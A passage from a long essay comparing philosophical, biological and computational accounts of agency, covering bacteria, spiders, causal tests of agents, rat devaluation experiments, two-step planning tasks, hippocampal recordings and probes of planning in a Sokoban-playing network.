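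Defenders of the standard theory reply that beliefs and intentions can guide someone who isn't consciously thinking about them. They also appeal to motor schemata, stored patterns of movement that the brain uses automatically to serve a person's goals. A driver doesn't represent each turn of the wheel but does intend to get home, and the steering is hard to explain without that intention.

The three conditions can accommodate the driver in a similar way. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the driver stops and weighs up two detours, and this ability is all that the comparison condition requires. But deliberation then explains only a small part of what agents do. The reply also fits the musician less well. Someone who plays eight notes a second has no time to think through alternatives to each one, yet the improvising itself seems to be a fine example of agency. The conditions don't require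 consciousness, so the musician's brain may be comparing phrases unnoticed, but good playing isn't enough to establish that it is.

Some philosophers go further and hold that agency never requires mental representations. Their view has trouble explaining how people plan a holiday or regret missing a train. Both involve thinking about situations that don't exist, so nothing in the present surroundings can guide the thought directly.

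### Bacteria and their norms

Unlike the accounts so far, which begin with people, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, begin with the simplest living things. They describe an agent as a system that does something by itself in an environment, according to goals or norms, and draw three requirements from this description.

The first is *individuality*, meaning the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making and repairing its own membrane, whereas a gas in a container has its limits set by the container. A desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer in this way, because the observer, also an agent, would need another observer to draw its own boundary, and so on.

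Another requirement is *interactional asymmetry*, meaning that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is hard to define. An agent needn't supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor does it have to be the dominant influence throughout, because someone diving off a cliff falls in almost exactly the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry in terms of changing the conditions of the interaction. In simplified notation, with $S$ for the state of the system and $E$ for the state of the environment,

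$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H(S).$$

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. In the third, the system changes a condition $p$ that governs both. The diver's muscles do this at the edge of the cliff, when they take the diver from standing on rock to falling through air.

Finally, *normativity* requires the system to regulate its interactions according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet doesn't meet this condition because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any norm. A kitten warmed by its mother isn't acting either, because although the warmth meets the kitten's needs, the mother provides it.

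A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three requirements. It produces itself, it changes its own movement by altering how its flagella rotate, and it would die if it kept swimming the wrong way. In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on each other and would run down in isolation, and it regulates its interactions with the environment in ways that help to sustain the network. A system is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction, so the person with tremors is still an agent when reaching for a glass. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) later extended the account from protocells, the simplest cell-like systems, to human autonomy.

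The bacterium doesn't seem to meet the modelling condition. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves say that it has no access to its own movements through space. It detects only the changing strength of a chemical signal, which tends to rise as it swims. It therefore has no representation of its place in the world, and nothing in the account suggests that it compares swimming with tumbling.

A utility-based robot taxi meets the three conditions but is probably not an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, because it doesn't sustain itself and its designers set its goals. So the three conditions are not simply a stricter definition of agency than theirs. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, and they allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might sustain themselves in the required way. But in 2009 they thought that artificial agents were still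 a long way off.

Adlam and colleagues take an agent's utilities as given, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues ask what makes an outcome good or bad *for the system*. If the taxi arrives late, its passenger is worse off, but it is unclear whether the taxi is. A defender of the three conditions can accept that this is a good question but deny that agency depends on the answer. A traveller who wants to keep her books dry is choosing between walking and taking the bus, whether that wish comes from metabolism, upbringing or an advertisement.

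### Spiders and memories

Harry Frankfurt thought that persons must reflect on their motives, but he required much less of agents in general. In a 1978 paper, he argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it, whatever caused it. Di Nucci, who wants to revive this idea, quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but still guides the car because the driver is ready and able to step in.

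Frankfurt thought that spiders, like people, guide their movements. A spider walking across a table differs from one that someone drags across on a string. *Mind and Reality*, a series of philosophy lectures, sets out the argument he built on this. The difference between acting and being moved is the same in spiders and people. Spiders neither deliberate nor have intentions, so intentions can't explain the difference in spiders, and therefore can't explain it in people either.

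*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions. One can also doubt that the difference is the same for spiders and people. A person guides their legs both when walking out of a room in protest and when walking to keep their balance, but only the protest depends on a view about what walking out will achieve.

A defender of the three conditions can accept Frankfurt's whole argument, so they don't need either objection. Frankfurt explains what makes a movement something that a creature does, and a creature could guide its legs perfectly without choosing where to go. His account also needs an independent way to identify the agent. A pupil adjusts to dim light by widening, but a mechanism in the eye makes this adjustment, not the person. Frankfurt draws this distinction himself, and it is hard to apply without already knowing which mechanisms count as the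 agent's own guidance.

In a 2024 proposal that Adlam and colleagues summarise, the biologist Michael Levin argues that even a memory inside an organism can be an agent. A traumatic memory can persist and spread in the brain although the person tries to suppress it, much as a simple organism keeps itself intact when something disturbs it. This idea may be useful to biologists who study how patterns maintain themselves. But the memory might return because trying not to think about something brings it to mind, in which case the person's efforts are keeping it going. Even if the memory maintains itself, that gives no reason to think it predicts what would happen if it did not return.

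### How small can an agent be?

Physicists have reason to want a notion of agency that doesn't depend on life or minds, because some interpretations of quantum mechanics refer to observers or agents, and it would be odd if fundamental physics had to mention people. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) place their account between demanding ones, such as those that require consciousness, and a very weak one that they find in a 2020 paper by the physicist Carlo Rovelli. As they read Rovelli, every physical system that interacts with another can count as an agent. They object that the word "agent" then adds nothing to "interaction".

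They instead define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way that feeds into its later interactions. This resembles the modelling condition, but they count even sorting incoming information into categories as modelling. A single electron can therefore be an agent in principle, because it has a position and a spin and could categorise its surroundings by these two properties. They also say that an elementary particle can't be an agent, because it has no parts. They reconcile these claims by making agency depend on the description. An atom can be an agent when described as a collection of particles, but not when described as a single unit.

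More complex agents have more complex models. Barzegar and colleagues rank systems with internal feedback loops above those that only categorise, and systems that draw on their own history higher still. The most sophisticated agents construct situations that haven't happened and use them to predict their next interaction, and only these agents come close to meeting the comparison condition.

The physicist Hans Briegel proposed a more concrete design, which Barzegar and colleagues discuss. Its memory is a network of short episodes, or "clips". Something the system perceives excites one clip, which excites another at random, and so on until a clip triggers an action. More advanced versions also create new clips of things that never happened. Such a system in a sense tries out possible futures before it acts. But if it acts on the first suitable clip it reaches, it doesn't compare that future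 with any other.

The electron shows how different two meanings of "model" can be. A magnetic field can deflect an electron one way or the other depending on its spin, so its later position carries information about its spin and affects what it encounters next. But the electron contains nothing that predicts what would happen if it went the other way. Barzegar and colleagues say that their account isn't trivial because it excludes some interacting systems. That is true, but their complaint about Rovelli partly applies to them too, since a physicist could describe everything this electron does without mentioning a model.

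They also suggest that their agents are a subclass of the self-sustaining systems that Barandiaran and colleagues describe. That can't be right if their agents include electrons, because an electron doesn't have to do anything to keep existing.

### Agents by interpretation

Daniel Dennett described taking the "intentional stance" towards something as predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He held that attributing these states is appropriate when it leads to successful predictions, and that there is no further question about whether the system *really* has them. Most defenders of the standard theory disagree and require an agent to have the right internal states.

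In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate whether a system is better described as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is better described as an agent, because a full account of its rule would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot of its behaviour.

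Their method starts with equal odds and applies Bayes' rule. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the probability from the device descriptions, then

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. In the device descriptions, it followed rules that determined each move from its last move and the contents of the next cell.

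Their formulas give sensible answers in simple cases. Suppose the triangle moves ten cells to the right, straight towards the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. The agent descriptions give this path a probability of about 1/44, which is a 1/4 chance that red is the goal, times 1/11 because the observer doesn't know how often the triangle makes mistakes. The device descriptions give it 1/286, because the observer doesn't know which of four moves the rule prescribes. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%. If the triangle then passes the balloon and continues for another ten cells, that probability falls below one in a thousand, because the rule "keep going right" now explains the path much better.

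The results depend on how the observer measures simplicity. If only the length of a description matters, a device description can include a general program for simulating agents, so it never needs to be much longer than the agent description. If computing time also counts, but the time agents spend planning does not, then almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing the agent descriptions to correct for this. They tested the method only in small grid worlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out.

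The AlphaGo network is the hardest of these examples to reconcile with the three conditions. It plays well even without the full program's search through possible continuations. Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive but think it strongly invites the intentional stance. A defender of the three conditions can answer, as with the lookup tables, that a network that compares positions and one that only matches patterns could make the same moves. An interpretationist can reply that the difference doesn't matter if the predictions are equally good. But it would matter to someone who wanted to know how well the network would play if the rules of Go changed.

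### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that one must make some choices, which they call a reference frame, before one can determine whether a system is an agent. They start from requirements much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each depends on such a choice.

An observer has to decide where the system ends. A person can use a stick to feel the way or to hit something, so the stick may belong to the person or to the environment. The observer also has to choose which causal variables to consider, because the same system can look like the source of its action under one choice and not under another. The observer must choose which goals to attribute to the system, too. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could be said to have that temperature as its goal, and a rock could be said to have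 the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out silly goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what the observer counts as a change. A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any variation in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say they haven't given a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a related doubt. There are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, so it may be impossible even in principle to sort systems into agents and non-agents.

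Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on a frame, it is no longer an objective feature of a system. But a property that depends on a frame can still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the platform, and both are facts. However, physicists can calculate one speed from the other, while Abel and colleagues have no rules yet for translating between frames of agency, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Until someone finds a good principle for choosing frames, the comparison with physics overstates what the account can do.

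Orseau and colleagues' account is less vulnerable to the regress that worries Barandiaran and colleagues, who argue that if an observer has to identify the agent, the observer must be an agent too. Orseau and colleagues' observer is a program that applies Bayes' rule, and a program can do that whether or not it is an agent.

The three conditions also depend partly on the choice of frame. A traveller who lets a phone compare the routes and always follows its advice may not meet the comparison condition during the journey, but the traveller and phone together do. Once someone has drawn a boundary, though, the observer can't choose whether anything inside it predicts the results of two actions, or whether those predictions control what the system does. In this respect, the conditions depend much less on perspective than a judgement about which description is more useful.

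### Counterfactual models and changing rules

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, also looks for a property that agents have regardless of how anyone describes them. He proposes that the essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. He calls it "super-explanatory", roughly because it is supposed to explain the other features agents typically share. The definition is meant to cover both natural and artificial agents.

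The view that modelling the outcomes of actions is enough for agency is the closest of the rival accounts to Adlam and colleagues' own. It leaves out only scoring the outcomes and acting on the best score. It implies that a person or program that can model the outcomes of actions but can't take any of them is an agent. That may be right for a person with paralysis, but it seems wrong for a weather program that models the effects of cloud seeding and can't seed clouds.

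Kagan and colleagues look for a condition that researchers can measure without first agreeing on a definition of agency. They divide systems into three classes according to how they process information. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system has an internal state, so its response can depend on the past, but it always processes information by the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

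$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).$$

Here $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the response, $\varepsilon_t$ is random error, $T_t$ is the current rule and $G$ determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all Class III systems are agents.

They compared a simulated thermostat with two simulated memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltages they have received. When they drove each device with a regular wave and plotted output against input, the thermostat produced two fixed gain levels. An ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, a sign of memory. An adaptive memristor, which adjusted its sensitivity to its own recent activity, traced a loop that drifted. When they increased the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive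 memristor became more sensitive, while the ordinary one settled at a constant level.

The thermostat is a strange example because a fixed clock, not the temperature, switches it on and off. Kagan and colleagues also list on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which are on/off controllers too, in Class II.

More fundamentally, the line between Class II and Class III depends on what one calls a rule. Take a device that multiplies each input by a stored number, then reduces that number by a tenth of its output. If the number starts at 1 and every input is 1, the outputs are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. One engineer may say that the rule has changed from "multiply by 1" to "multiply by 0.9", which makes the device Class III, while another may say that the rule never changes and the stored number is just memory, which makes it Class II. Kagan and colleagues make a similar choice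 when they treat the ordinary memristor's changing resistance as a state and the adaptive one's changing sensitivity as a change of rule. The sensitivity changes more slowly, which may justify their choice. It is still a choice, though, and very like the one about adaptation that Abel and colleagues describe, even though Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence.

The condition also conflicts with the strict sense of agency. Suppose the robot taxi's program never changes. If the taxi's map and traffic reports count as memory, the taxi belongs to Class II, so it can't be an agent on Kagan and colleagues' view. Adlam and colleagues don't require learning, so the taxi could still meet all of their conditions.

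### One dispute or several?

The same three systems get quite different verdicts from these accounts:

| Requirement | Bacterium swimming towards food | AlphaGo's policy network | Robot taxi with a fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, compares and selects | Apparently not | Not established | Yes |
| Sustains itself by its own norms | Yes | No | No |
| Is best described by a goal | Perhaps | Yes | Probably |
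| Changes its own processing rule | Probably | No | No |

The bacterium probably gets a "yes" in the last row because it adjusts its sensitivity to chemicals as it swims. No requirement in the table is a weaker version of another, so the accounts don't form a single scale from lenient to strict.

We can test whether a dispute is only about a word by dropping the word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without the word "agent", Adlam and colleagues and Barandiaran and colleagues could agree on everything about the bacterium. It keeps itself alive by regulating its movement, and it doesn't compare possible futures. Frankfurt could add that a spider guides its legs, and that this is different from both keeping itself alive and comparing futures. These accounts mostly describe separate abilities, all of which humans have.

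The choice of definition still affects what counts as an agent. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk asks whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. She compares the account based on intention with the one based on self-maintenance, and argues that only the second can show that they are. Someone who switches between senses of "agent" partway through such an argument could reach a conclusion that neither sense supports.

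Other disagreements remain under the ban. Dreyfus and the defenders of the standard theory disagree about whether a skilled driver's brain represents the goal of getting home, and new evidence about brains could change their views. Dennett and the realists disagree about whether a system has beliefs and desires apart from their usefulness in predicting it. That dispute matters for the three conditions because a world-model is supposed to be inside the system, not just a convenient way for others to describe its behaviour.

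## Testing animals and machines for deliberation

If a world-model has to be inside a system, a tester has to change something a world-model would take into account, such as what an action leads to, and check whether the system's behaviour changes to match. It isn't enough that describing the system as having a world-model is convenient. With some animals and most artificial networks, the tester can also look inside the system.

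### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this standard, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

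Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$(0.75 \times 0.9) + (0.25 \times 0.1) = 0.7,$$

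and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose a tester makes the ice so treacherous that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four. Left becomes the better choice, because a mouse that sets off to the left usually ends up on the right. If the tester also moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, going right is best again.

An ordinary causal diagram of this set-up has one variable for the mouse's move, one for its position and one for whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and the mechanism for the move is the mouse's policy. The tester changes one of the first two mechanisms, holds the other fixed and checks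 whether the policy changes.

The tester can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the tester changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adapting to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify every decision and utility, but the proof needs strong assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the tester makes, which people don't do and the selection condition doesn't require.

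The mouse also has to know about the change. If the tester alters the ice for a single trial without warning, the mouse will go right as usual, whether or not it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse find out through repeated trials. This makes the test easier to pass without a world-model, because a mouse that just repeats whatever recently brought it cheese will also switch sides after enough failures. A mouse that switched before experiencing the results of switching, for example after watching someone move the cheese, would be better evidence of a world-model.

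Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has been converted into a cooler. Like Levine's thermostat with the air conditioner, it doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its successes, they likewise consider the training process an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops changing when training ends.

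The designers' adaptation doesn't help a machine meet the three conditions, just as any modelling by evolution doesn't help the digger wasp meet them. Treating the machine and its designers as one unit would also count too many things as agents. A doorstop would have a different shape if doors worked differently, because a carpenter would have cut it differently. The doorstop and the carpenter together include an agent only because the carpenter is one.

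Including the creation process makes more sense for Kenton and colleagues' own purpose of finding out what a system's behaviour is aimed at. They discuss a program that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user. If engineers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how content alters people's opinions would change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The program may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though a diagram without the mechanisms suggests otherwise.

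A thermostat would be harder to classify if it checked after ten minutes whether the room had moved towards the set temperature, and reversed its rule if it hadn't. It could cope with the converted heater without its designers' help, but whether it had changed its policy would depend on how we define a policy, much as Kagan and colleagues' classes depend on how we define a rule. A critical reader of *Discovering Agents*, DeepMind's summary of the work for a general audience, objects that ordinary variables and mechanisms have no clear boundary between them, partly because a reflective agent can change its policy in response to a single event. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the tester includes. For example, if the tester leaves out the cheese, the mouse seems to want to be on the right for its own sake.

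The better thermostat doesn't predict what reversing will do or compare it with anything, so a system can pass the causal test without meeting the comparison condition. Failing the test is more informative, because a system that meets all three conditions and has learned that its actions now have different effects should usually change what it does when a different action becomes best.

### Changing what outcomes are worth

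A tester can also change how much an animal wants an action's outcome without changing the action's effects. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food the rats had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. They did this by letting the rats eat the food and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything, and the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. This happened both when the rats had received the two foods on separate days and when they had received them alternately within each session.

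The control group had also learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that its aversion was about as strong, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, because it produced nothing. A rat that had learned only that pressing was good would have kept pressing. The natural explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

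The rats changed what they did when the value of an action's outcome changed. This is good evidence that rats meet the modelling condition, at least in a small way, because they seem to predict what follows from an action. The change in behaviour also bears on the selection condition, but it is weaker evidence of comparison. A rat with one lever may weigh pressing it against doing something else, or the thought of the food may simply put it off pressing.

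However, rats don't always work out the new value for themselves. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then became ill once. In a later test, they pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again since the illness. It seems the rats had to taste it to discover they no longer liked it.

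Other researchers had found that rats reduced their efforts without this extra taste, and Balleine and colleagues suspected that this effect depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever or the reverse, to get sugar solution. Half received the lithium injection immediately afterwards, and the others received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again after their illness made them perform the first action less too.

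So the devaluation test can mislead in both directions. A rat that keeps pressing may be predicting the sugar correctly but relying on an outdated value for it. When a rat stops performing the last action before the reward, it may not be predicting anything. Balleine and colleagues attribute this effect to a more automatic response to signs of the reward.

After a lot of practice, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and psychologists then call the pressing a habit. Such habits can form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), 13 rats learned to press a lever that slid into the cage at the start of each trial. After one training session, rats that had just eaten their fill of the reward pressed less. By the sixth session, eating their fill beforehand no longer reduced their pressing.

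In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned to press one lever after one signal and another lever after a different signal. Lithium injections then gave some of them an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning. When the levers delivered nothing, these rats still pressed the correct lever, as often as rats without the aversion. When the levers delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the other rats. They knew which lever to press and disliked the pellets, but they didn't combine that knowledge with their dislike until the pellets returned.

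An animal with a habit like this can still meet the three conditions, which require only abilities. The rats in the 2017 experiment passed the test after one session, and a few more sessions probably didn't destroy their ability to predict what pressing would bring.

Practising with alternatives seems to keep that ability in use. In one experiment, children who had practised choosing between two actions avoided the one whose reward had lost its appeal, while those who had practised each action on its own, equally often, chose both about equally. Dickinson proposes that someone who performs one action constantly stops finding out what happens when they don't perform it, and so loses track of what the action causes.

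### Separating planning from stored values

To compare two actions, an agent must be able to revise its opinion of an action it didn't take. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a two-step task in which such revisions can be detected from people's choices. On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a yellow screen 70% of the time and a green screen 30% of the time, and B does the opposite. On each screen, the person chooses between two further options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

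Suppose somebody chooses A, which usually leads to another screen, but lands on the green screen and wins. A model-free learner, which relies on stored values, becomes more likely to choose A again because a win followed it. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because the green screen now looks better and B leads there more often.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the best option on each screen seemed to be worth 0.5 before the win, and the best option on the green screen now seems to be worth 0.6. The planner's values are

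$$A: (0.7 \times 0.5) + (0.3 \times 0.6) = 0.53$$

$$B: (0.3 \times 0.5) + (0.7 \times 0.6) = 0.57.$$

The model-free learner might instead have raised its stored value for A from 0.5 to 0.6 and left B at 0.5.

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found signs of both strategies. People were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, as a model-free learner would be. But the effect of winning also depended on whether the first choice had led to its usual screen, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. They estimated how much each strategy contributed to each person's choices, and the median weights were 61% for stored values and 39% for planning.

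The statistical model calculates both sets of values on every trial and mixes them, so a weight of 39% doesn't mean that people planned on 39% of trials. With the illustrative numbers above, the median person's mixed value is about 0.57 for A and 0.53 for B, so they would lean towards A even though their planning favours B. Such a person meets the comparison condition, but on this trial the stored values outweigh the result of the comparison.

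The balance also depends on the people and the task. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found an average planning weight of 0.63, well above the 2011 figure. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that planning earned people little extra money in the original task, and uses data from a newer version in which planning earns more. People with a low planning weight in the original task may therefore have sensibly decided that planning wasn't worth the effort. The two strategies also aren't clearly separate in the brain. Daw and colleagues expected signals in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, to reflect only stored values, but the signals also reflected planning.

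A more serious criticism is that a model-free learner can imitate the planner. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that such a learner could treat how the previous trial ended as part of its present situation. It would need only four situations: it last won on green, lost on green, won on yellow or lost on yellow. For each one, it stores how often A and B have won. Because the chances of winning drift slowly, B tends to win after a win on green. The learner learns this by trial and error and chooses B without predicting which screen B leads to.

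This explanation fits some experiments better than others. With the illustrative values, the learner has to discover that choosing B is rewarded 57% of the time and choosing A 53%. It would need to try each about 300 times in that situation before the difference was as large as the typical error in its estimate. A person with 201 trials in total probably can't learn the rule that way. An animal that trains for months might, and *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018) describes a version of the task for rats. A person who understands the task can instead work out the rule "go back to where you last won" once and then follow it without planning.

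Conversely, researchers can mistake other behaviour for model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers whether people who seem to be learning this way could be treating two choices in a row as a single action. Someone who planned "A, then the left option" and won might repeat the whole sequence, which would look like reinforcement of A.

A tester could distinguish planning from the imitation by telling people that A and B have swapped destinations, then recording their next choice before they experience any results. A planner can use this information immediately, whereas a learner relying on the stored values for the four situations would still favour the old choices. This is essentially the causal test with the mouse, without the repeated trials that let a simple learner pass.

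### Looking for the alternatives inside

Researchers can look for representations of two options in an animal's brain, rather than inferring from its behaviour that it has considered both. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded hippocampal activity in 12 rats running through a maze whose central path split into left and right arms. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. If cells for the right arm fire while the rat is still on the central path, their activity represents somewhere the rat could go.

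As the rats approached the fork, this activity sometimes alternated between the left and right arms, switching about every eighth of a second in step with a brain rhythm called theta. A rat running at 50 centimetres per second covers only about 6 centimetres in that time. Within each theta cycle, the activity tended to represent the rat's current location first and then a possible location.

Kay and colleagues found 141 periods in which the activity switched arms on at least four successive turns. To test whether such periods could arise by chance, they shuffled the order of the turns 10,000 times. The real data contained more alternation than almost all of the shuffled versions ($P = 0.0034$), and 93 of the 141 periods were also unlikely to have arisen by chance when tested individually. The alternation often occurred while rats were running fast, without the pauses and head movements that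 researchers usually take as signs of deliberation. Individual cells were also more likely to skip every other turn when a rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back.

This resembles the arrangement in which an agent uses one workspace for one action at a time. The activity represents the two arms in turn, so it doesn't blend them. But the recordings show only that the hippocampus represents both places. For the rat to meet the comparison condition, its brain must also evaluate what it would find in each arm and keep track of which value belongs to which arm.

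The alternating activity didn't reliably predict which way a rat would turn. It could still play a role in choosing, because a fair comparison might give both options equal time whichever one the rat chooses. But the result fits equally well with the alternation having nothing to do with the choice. The task doesn't distinguish these possibilities either, because a rat could succeed by remembering which arm it visited last and going to the other one.

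The hippocampus also switches between representing the direction a rat is facing and the opposite direction, even when the rat is running steadily forwards. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) suggests that this activity may represent possibilities in general, not only futures the animal is considering. However, *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) discusses evidence that the prefrontal cortex, a region that contributes to decisions, also represents possible paths on alternate turns of the theta rhythm. If the two regions work together, the alternation could supply the options for a decision made outside the hippocampus.

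Kay and colleagues suggest that the alternation may drive decisions, but they didn't disrupt it to test this. An experimenter could suppress the activity only when it represents the right arm, leaving the rat's sense of its current location intact. If the rat then neglected the right arm even when it held better food, this would suggest that the activity contributes to the choice. A devaluation test could strengthen the evidence: the experimenter could make the food from one arm unpleasant, return the rat to the maze, and see whether it avoids that arm on its first run. If rats normally avoid the arm but don't when the experimenter disrupts the alternation, they probably use the alternation to work out where to go.

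### Intervening inside a trained network

Such experiments are much easier on an artificial network, because researchers can read and change any part of it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

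The network is "model-free" in the usual machine-learning sense, because its designers didn't build a world-model into it. The experiment tested whether it is also model-free in the sense used so far, meaning that it chooses without predicting consequences. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence what it does.

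To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Because "never" is correct for most squares, a probe that always predicted it would be right most of the time, so they used a score that gives equal weight to each possible answer. On this score, the probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, so they were using information that the network had worked out.

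Together, the predictions for individual squares form routes from boxes to targets. The network appears to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to work on several boxes at once. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate as it waited. Waiting also helped it solve more puzzles, and this benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the plans.

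To find out whether the network uses its plans, researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

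| Layer changed | Player takes long path | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control rates for the player's path varied greatly between untrained probes, so about 30% is only a rough estimate of a random disturbance's effect. Even so, the network clearly tends to do what the altered plan specifies. The experiment resembles the test of swapping a delivery robot's scores, and it is good evidence that the network's plans control its behaviour, as the selection condition requires. The plans also predict where boxes will go, so the network meets at least part of the modelling condition.

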